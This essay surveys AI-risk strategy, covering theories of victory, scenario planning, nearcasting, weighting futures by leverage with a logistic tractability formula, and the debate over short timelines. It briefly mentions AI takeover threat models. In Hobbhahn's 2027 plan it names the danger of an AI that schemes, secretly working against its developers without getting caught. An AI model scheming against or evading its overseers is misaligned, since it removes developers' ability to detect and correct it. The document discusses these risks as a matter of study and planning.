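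These requirements rule out some of the six futures. They exclude alignment by chance, because nobody can act on "getting lucky." They also exclude a future as precarious as the nuclear balance, since deterrence works only while the nuclear powers behave rationally. Convergence Analysis explains in an earlier post why stability matters. A constant 1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe adds up to about 63 percent over a century, so the yearly risk should keep falling. Convergence Analysis accepts that an easier but less lasting success might be worth pursuing first, to gain time.

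Convergence Analysis discusses three candidate accounts of success without choosing among them. The first is a moratorium, in which countries agree to indefinitely stop AI development beyond some threshold. This would take unprecedented coordination and tight control of computing power. The second is an "AI Leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system or AI-equipped agency with the power to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. It would make a moratorium much easier to enforce, but a mistake in building it might be impossible to correct. The third is defensive acceleration, which means developing protective technologies ahead of harmful ones. Companies have weak commercial reasons to develop the protective ones first, and people can't always tell in advance whether a technology will be protective or harmful.

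Convergence Analysis argues that it is easier to bring about one outcome than to avoid several. It compares this to chess, where a beginner may do better to learn one arrangement of pieces than to study every opening trap. But the endgame of an AI strategy is partly defined by the outcomes it avoids. Nobody can conclude that the risk is negligible without checking for loss of control, misuse, war and anything else that could be fatal, so a theory of victory still needs threat models.

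One reason people leave success vague, according to *What does success look like*, is that end goals involve claims about values and about what is good for people, and are easier to criticize. It can be easier to describe a process, such as having AI systems align their successors, but then one has to be sure it will work. MIRI's preferred scenario, the Halt, has some of this problem. It would last until researchers have justified confidence that AI development can resume safely, which might take decades, and Barnett and Scher list "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks.

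### Testing strategies against several futures

A strategist can use threat models and theories of victory to test a proposed strategy. Convergence Analysis recommends doing this through scenario planning. The strategist picks a few uncertain features of the world that matter for decisions, such as when human-level AI arrives and how hard alignment is. Three possible values for each of these two features give nine scenarios. For each scenario, the strategist asks whether the strategy would avert the threats and help bring about a success.

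Strategists need to vary the features together because the best value of one can depend on another. For example, if alignment is easy, getting human-level AI in five years might be preferable to getting it in twenty, even though the later date may seem better when considered alone. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Kilian and colleagues used 14 features, which gave 15,116,544 scenarios, and reduced them to four using expert forecasts. Convergence Analysis notes that the result is only as predictive as those forecasts, and it had turned to scenario planning because it didn't trust forecasts about AI very much.

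*Analysis of global AI governance strategies* (2024), by Martin and colleagues, keeps the problem manageable by comparing three strategies mainly on how hard alignment is and how much time is available. Cooperative development does best when alignment is easier and there is more time. Seeking a strategic advantage becomes more viable when time is shorter or alignment is moderately hard, though this strategy itself creates the most risk. A global moratorium may be necessary if alignment is very hard or time is extremely short, but it is the hardest of the three to achieve.

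Barnett and Scher name this paper as one of the two most similar to their own. They ask what would make each of their four scenarios viable, what its main difficulties are and what a successful end would look like, and they list about 400 research questions. They have seen no credible account of how the Light-Touch scenario would stay stable. Their "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand, is a good example of an intermediate goal. They think even people who doubt that misalignment is a serious danger have reason to build it, because its monitoring would also help against terrorism.

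A more recent strategy is to put off choosing between futures. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) recommend that governments avoid overregulation in the short term while building their capacity. They argue that some policies reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. BlueDot's *Visions of Victory*, a unit in an online course, presents this approach as one for people who don't know which world they are in, and pairs it with the IAPS report. The approach depends on governments having enough warning to use their new capacity.

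All this work seems to have developed in parallel with Stein-Perlman's post. Convergence Analysis takes the term "theory of victory" from warfare, and Rethink Priorities was already using it in its 2022 survey. The two closest predecessors to Barnett and Scher's work are papers from 2024.

### Strategic perspectives

If Stein-Perlman rewrote his post, he would probably discuss strategic perspectives, which are ways of seeing the AI situation itself. In Maas's *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* (2022), each perspective combines assumptions about technology and politics with a theory of victory, historical analogies, intermediate goals and near-term actions. Maas lists fifteen, the last a placeholder for anything he hasn't thought of. The "Partisan" perspective calls for picking a champion and helping it develop powerful AI first and safely. The "Coalitional" one calls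 for creating a joint program that averts a race, and the "Containing" one for delaying such AI or preventing it altogether.

In the race example, a Partisan thinks the right winner could make winning good, while someone who favors Containing may doubt that anyone can win safely. A strategist could work through the same problem from several perspectives and see which goals come up each time. A commenter on Maas's introduction describes a shift from asking which perspectives are true to trying to "inhabit" each one and generate ideas within it.

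In another comment, a reader who identified with ten of the perspectives objected that people should more or less do everything on the list. Maas agreed that the perspectives can be combined but said that some conflict. Supporting one champion makes it harder to build a coalition, and advocates of some perspectives recommend talking openly to policymakers about human-level AI, while advocates of others would rather avoid the subject. He tentatively preferred a mixture, mainly of research, work on existing AI systems, flexible regulation and building up the field. If time were extremely short and the chances of alignment reasonably good, he would switch to policies written for advanced AI and to preparing to align the first such system. If the chances of alignment were extremely low, he would switch to containment.

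## Choosing which futures to plan for

Maas would change his advice if time were very short or alignment very hard, and nobody knows whether either is true. A strategist can study these questions further, plan in detail for one plausible future, or divide her effort among several futures according to how much good she could do in each. These options correspond roughly to Stein-Perlman's frames of exploration, nearcasting and leverage.

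Exploration is research done without a particular goal or actor in mind, in the expectation that a clearer picture of the future will help somebody. It includes forecasting, and Stein-Perlman would perhaps also include subjects as remote as decision theory and digital minds. It also includes finding better concepts. For example, he restates success as an alignment tax low enough for developers to accept. Suppose aligning a system adds 30 percent to its cost and the developer would accept only 20 percent (both numbers are invented). A technique that cuts the tax to 15 percent would be enough, and so would a law that makes the developer accept 35 percent. The restatement lets a strategist compare a technical project with a political one, because both narrow the gap between the tax and what the developer will accept, though it adds no facts about AI.

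Exploration has no obvious end, which is a drawback. Stein-Perlman notes that it mainly increases people's influence over futures in which powerful AI arrives late, presumably because they then have time to use the results.

### Nearcasting

Holden Karnofsky's nearcasting assumes that transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's. It suits people who can't wait for more information before they plan. Karnofsky took the name from election "nowcasts", which estimate who would win if the vote were held now.

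Stein-Perlman begins by describing the near future in question. He asks what goals people should have in it, what important actions they could take, and which facts make those actions possible. He then looks for available interventions. Finally, he asks how the real world is likely to differ from this description, and how the differences affect the goals and interventions.

Karnofsky's own 2022 nearcast follows Magma, a fictional company whose leaders believe they could build transformative AI within about a year. One goal is to avoid a race, and one possible action is for Magma to make deals with its rivals, such as giving them shares in the company. Stein-Perlman quotes Karnofsky as saying that such deals could become easier once Magma looks likely to lead, since companies today disagree widely about which of them will matter. The deals therefore depend on what rivals believe, which a general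 discussion of cooperation could easily miss. An intervention might be to arrange independent tests that show who is ahead.

The main risk is that the world changes before the key events. Karnofsky admits that his scenario, which puts transformative AI a year away in a world like today's, implies a more abrupt transition than he expects. Some of his other assumptions are out of date. He assumed that developers would train AI mainly by having people approve or disapprove of what it did on many kinds of task. By early 2025, the leading models were also learning through large amounts of reinforcement learning, and they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Lintz (2025), in *The Game Board has been Flipped*, cites this change, the Trump presidency and the achievements of the Chinese company DeepSeek among the reasons for people in AI governance to rethink their work.

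Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, described another change in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. He said safety work had once needed theorists, policy people and others who could find their own projects, but there was now useful work for people with almost any skill. A strategist who had planned in 2022 for a field of theorists would have needed a new plan.

Nearcasts therefore need to be redone every year or so. Karnofsky sees a benefit in this, because comparing successive nearcasts shows which conclusions hold up. He considers it one of the few ways to learn from experience in this field, though not a good one.

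### Hobbhahn's plan for 2027

Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the six sketches of success, published what amounts to a new nearcast in January 2025. In *What's the short timeline plan?* he imagines an AI company telling him that it will build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 and will carry out his plan, but won't accept more than three months' delay. Magma could delay for six to 24 months, but a plan that allows only three has to rely on methods that already exist.

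Hobbhahn's median forecast is that AI will be able to reliably do eight-hour machine-learning engineering tasks in 2026 and replace a top researcher at an AI company in 2027. He forecasts that companies will have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers by 2028. His case for having a plan requires only that readers give such a timeline more than a 10 percent chance.

He is deliberately pessimistic about safety, assuming no breakthroughs in alignment, no major treaties or big new laws in the United States or Britain, and no company willing to stop racing. On those assumptions, he thinks catastrophe is the default outcome unless two conditions are met. The company must have strong protection against theft of its models by the time AI can replace a top researcher. And the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research must not be successfully scheming, or secretly working against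 its developers without getting caught.

One commenter objected that a plan which assumes governments won't react leaves out everything people could do to make them react. Cautious assumptions in nearcasting prevent wishful thinking, but when they are about what other people will do, they can hide opportunities to influence those people.

The forecast of AI capabilities has held up well so far. By late 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had proved theorems that had been open for decades. Another short-timeline scenario, *AI 2027*, correctly predicted that coding agents would rise and quickly take over in early 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, helped write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge. These successes make Hobbhahn's later dates more credible,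 but they provide little evidence for his assumptions about governments.

### Weighting futures

A likely future can still be a poor one to work on if nothing anyone does now would affect it. Stein-Perlman therefore starts with each future's probability and adjusts it for leverage. In his clearest example, human-level AI arriving in 2050 deserves more work than the same event in 3000, because people today can foresee its circumstances better, have more effect on them, and can't leave the work to researchers in later centuries.

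The same reasoning applies to smaller differences. Someone who studies futures in which AI arrives in 2030 is putting off work on a 2040 arrival, which people can still do if AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030. Stein-Perlman also tentatively favors planning for futures in which AI improves very fast late in its development, because if it improves slowly, the whole field will have longer to see what is happening and respond.

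Stein-Perlman adds that researchers should give more weight to futures they are well suited to analyze, and to analysis that is also useful in other futures. Work on any one future presumably has diminishing returns, so the field as a whole should spread its work across different futures. Within a future, researchers can also look for the points where their work would have the most effect, such as the first few deployments of powerful AI.

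Vaniver, whose work on this topic Stein-Perlman later recommended, warns that planners sometimes condition on impact, meaning they assume they are in a future where their work matters and forget how unlikely that future is. Vaniver advises them to weight by impact instead, by estimating plausibility and tractability separately and then combining the estimates.

In Vaniver's example, the political appetite for AI regulation runs from 0 to 10, and lower values are more likely. Work matters most in the middle, because any law will be inadequate if the appetite is too low, and good laws will pass anyway if it is high enough. About two thirds of the possible impact lies between 4 and 6, a range with only a 20 percent chance. Someone who conditions on impact would plan for 5 and treat 3 and 7 alike, while someone who weights by impact would give 3 more attention than 7 because it is more likely.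 She would also remember that the appetite will probably fall outside the range where she can do the most good, which matters if she could spend her time on something else.

### The formula for tractability

Stein-Perlman suggests a formula for how the chance of success affects tractability. Let *x* be how well prepared a world is, and suppose that each unit of work adds the same amount to *x*. Suppose also that the probability of victory, *p*, follows a logistic curve:

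*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The odds of victory, *p*/(1 − *p*), are then e^*x*, so *x* is the logarithm of the odds, and work raises the log-odds at a constant rate. The gain in probability from a little more work is the slope of the curve:

d*p*/d*x* = e^(−*x*) / (1 + e^(−*x*))² = *p*(1 − *p*)

This is largest at *p* = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. Dividing by 0.25 gives 4*p*(1 − *p*), the tractability of any world relative to one with even odds. The result is 1 at *p* = 0.5, 0.36 at *p* = 0.1 and about 0.04 at *p* = 0.01. It is the same for a 90 percent chance as for a 10 percent chance, since a world that will almost certainly succeed needs little help.

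Suppose a project raises the odds of victory by a tenth. If the chance of victory starts at 50 percent, it rises by about 2.4 percentage points. If it starts at 10 percent, it rises by 0.9 points, and if it starts at 1 percent, by only 0.1 points.

The formula can overturn a ranking by probability. In this example, all the numbers are invented:

| | Future A | Future B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the future | 0.3 | 0.2 |
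| P(victory) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Relative tractability | 0.36 | 1 |
| Score (probability × tractability) | 0.108 | 0.2 |
| Score if neglect makes work on A four times as valuable | 0.432 | 0.2 |

A is more likely, but B scores higher until neglect is counted. Any neglect multiplier above about 1.85 puts A first. The result is also sensitive to P(victory). If A's chance of success is really 2 percent, its final score falls to about 0.09 and B is ahead again. Few people could confidently tell a 10 percent chance of a future going well from a 2 percent chance, and Stein-Perlman lists P(victory) among the things he is most confused about.

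### Where the formula fails

The formula applies only to a world for which a single logistic curve is appropriate. Suppose that in a future called "AGI in 2030", alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and the chance of victory is 1 percent if it is hard and 99 percent if it is easy. Work has a relative tractability of about 0.04 in either case, and so about 0.04 overall. Applying the formula to the average chance of victory, 50 percent, would instead give the maximum tractability of 1, which is about 25 times too high.

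This is a serious practical problem because people often say "50 percent" when they don't know which kind of world they are in. A strategist who gives even odds has to ask whether she expects a close contest or is unsure which kind of world she is in. If she is unsure, she should split the future into narrower ones before applying the formula.

Stein-Perlman weakly suspects that the true distribution has heavier tails than the logistic. For a given chance of victory, heavier tails make desperate situations less tractable, though they might seem to offer more hope. The table compares the logistic with the normal distribution, which has lighter tails, and the Cauchy, which has much heavier ones. Each entry is the slope of the curve at that chance of victory, divided by its slope at a chance of 0.5.

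| P(victory) | Normal | Logistic | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.440 | 0.360 | 0.095 |
| 0.01 | 0.067 | 0.040 | 0.001 |

With heavy tails, the probability falls slowly, so a world has to be very far from adequate preparation before its chance of success drops to 1 percent. The curve is almost flat there, so a little more preparation hardly changes that chance. If Stein-Perlman's suspicion is right, his formula gives too much weight to nearly hopeless and nearly safe futures.

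All these figures are for small additions of work. A government program large enough to move a world most of the way up the curve could do far more good than the slope at the starting point suggests.

The model also leaves out spillover between futures. Stein-Perlman points out that work on AGI in 2030 should be almost as good for AGI in 2031 as work aimed directly at 2031. A strategist could account for this by adding up what a project achieves in every future. Suppose, in the invented example, that work aimed at A is half as valuable in B as work aimed at B, while work aimed at B is useless in A. Before the adjustment for neglect, work aimed at A then scores 0.108 + 0.1 = 0.208, slightly more than the 0.2 for work aimed at B, so spillover can change which project ranks first.

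### The dispute over short timelines

Stein-Perlman thinks that short timelines are one of the biggest reasons to give a future more weight than its probability, and others have since made the same case with numbers. Trevor Levin, in a 2026 post on the EA Forum, asks when the most important decisions about AI will happen and how much difference one person's work could make to them. He takes estimates of the first from Ryan Greenblatt and multiplies them by his own guesses about the second:

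| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage multiplier | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Levin justifies the multipliers by neglectedness and tractability. If AI arrives later, more people, including world leaders, will probably be working on the problem. If it arrives soon, people already know which companies, techniques and politicians are likely to be involved.

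He applies the weights to someone considering a master's degree in 2027 and 2028. The degree would make her 40 percent more effective until 2036 and make no difference after that. On the unweighted shares, taking the degree scores 1.4 × 45 = 63 for the years to 2036, and starting work immediately scores 60. On the weighted shares, the degree scores about 61 and starting work immediately about 87.

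Levin says his multipliers are quite possibly "totally wrong". He adapted them from answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey at his employer, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). But if the middle periods keep a multiplier of 1, the degree in his example is a mistake with any multiplier above 1.2 for the years before 2029, well below his 3. The example is less convincing as a general argument for planning around short timelines, because a modest benefit that expires in 2036 is easy to give up.

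The main case against prioritizing short timelines is Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill. They accept that short timelines are more neglected and carry a higher risk of AI takeover, but argue that longer ones give people time to gain money, researchers and understanding. They also think the usual argument for prioritizing short timelines leaves out how good the future would be without an AI takeover, which matters because preventing one achieves less if a small group then seizes power anyway.

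Taylor and MacAskill compare futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each one, they multiply rough probabilities of avoiding other disasters, such as extreme concentration of power, war and the triumph of bad values:

| Automation of AI research | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| By end of 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| By end of 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
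| By end of 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Both rank 2035 best. An earlier date makes extreme concentration of power more likely, and a later one gives China and other authoritarian states more influence. Taylor's inputs for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, but this doesn't change her ranking. Both say 2027 could easily have come first if they had made the estimates on a different day. They consider the extra factor more important than their numbers for it.

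Taylor and MacAskill's conclusion depends on the kind of work. Someone trying to prevent a takeover should favor planning for 2027 over 2035 if the absolute reduction in risk she could achieve is 30 to 50 percent larger in the 2027 case. They find a difference that large plausible for experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately. It is less plausible for donors, because new organizations can't absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. People trying to improve the future in other ways should tentatively plan for more than ten years, because a takeover would waste their work, and Taylor and MacAskill think takeover is less likely on long timelines.

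Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* (2026) that the answer also depends heavily on how likely one thinks doom is overall. If doom is unlikely, most of the danger may lie in unusually short timelines, so those are the ones to work on. If doom is very likely, the futures with a reasonable chance of avoiding it may mostly have long timelines. Stein-Perlman's formula gives the same result. With invented chances of victory of 50 percent on short timelines and 90 percent on long ones, short timelines are almost three times as tractable. With chances of 10 and 50 percent, long timelines are almost three times as tractable. So two strategists can agree about when AI will arrive and that short timelines are more dangerous, yet have good reason to work on different futures.

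Delaney adds that someone who prepares for AI to arrive early can change plans if it doesn't, while someone who prepares for a late arrival has no time to change if it comes early. But some projects, such as building a movement or negotiating certain international agreements, take years and can't be rushed.

Evidence that AI is progressing quickly should raise the probability of short timelines, but it doesn't show that work aimed at short timelines has more leverage. It may even mean that slow projects have less leverage, since a three-year project can't help with a decision that will be made in two years. Delaney finds the reasons for acting on short timelines a bit stronger on balance, and suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile, the date by which one thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the AI being forecast will have arrived. That is an average for the field. He thinks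 people at leading AI companies and in key government jobs should plan for much earlier dates, and high-school students for later ones, even if they all agree on the forecast.
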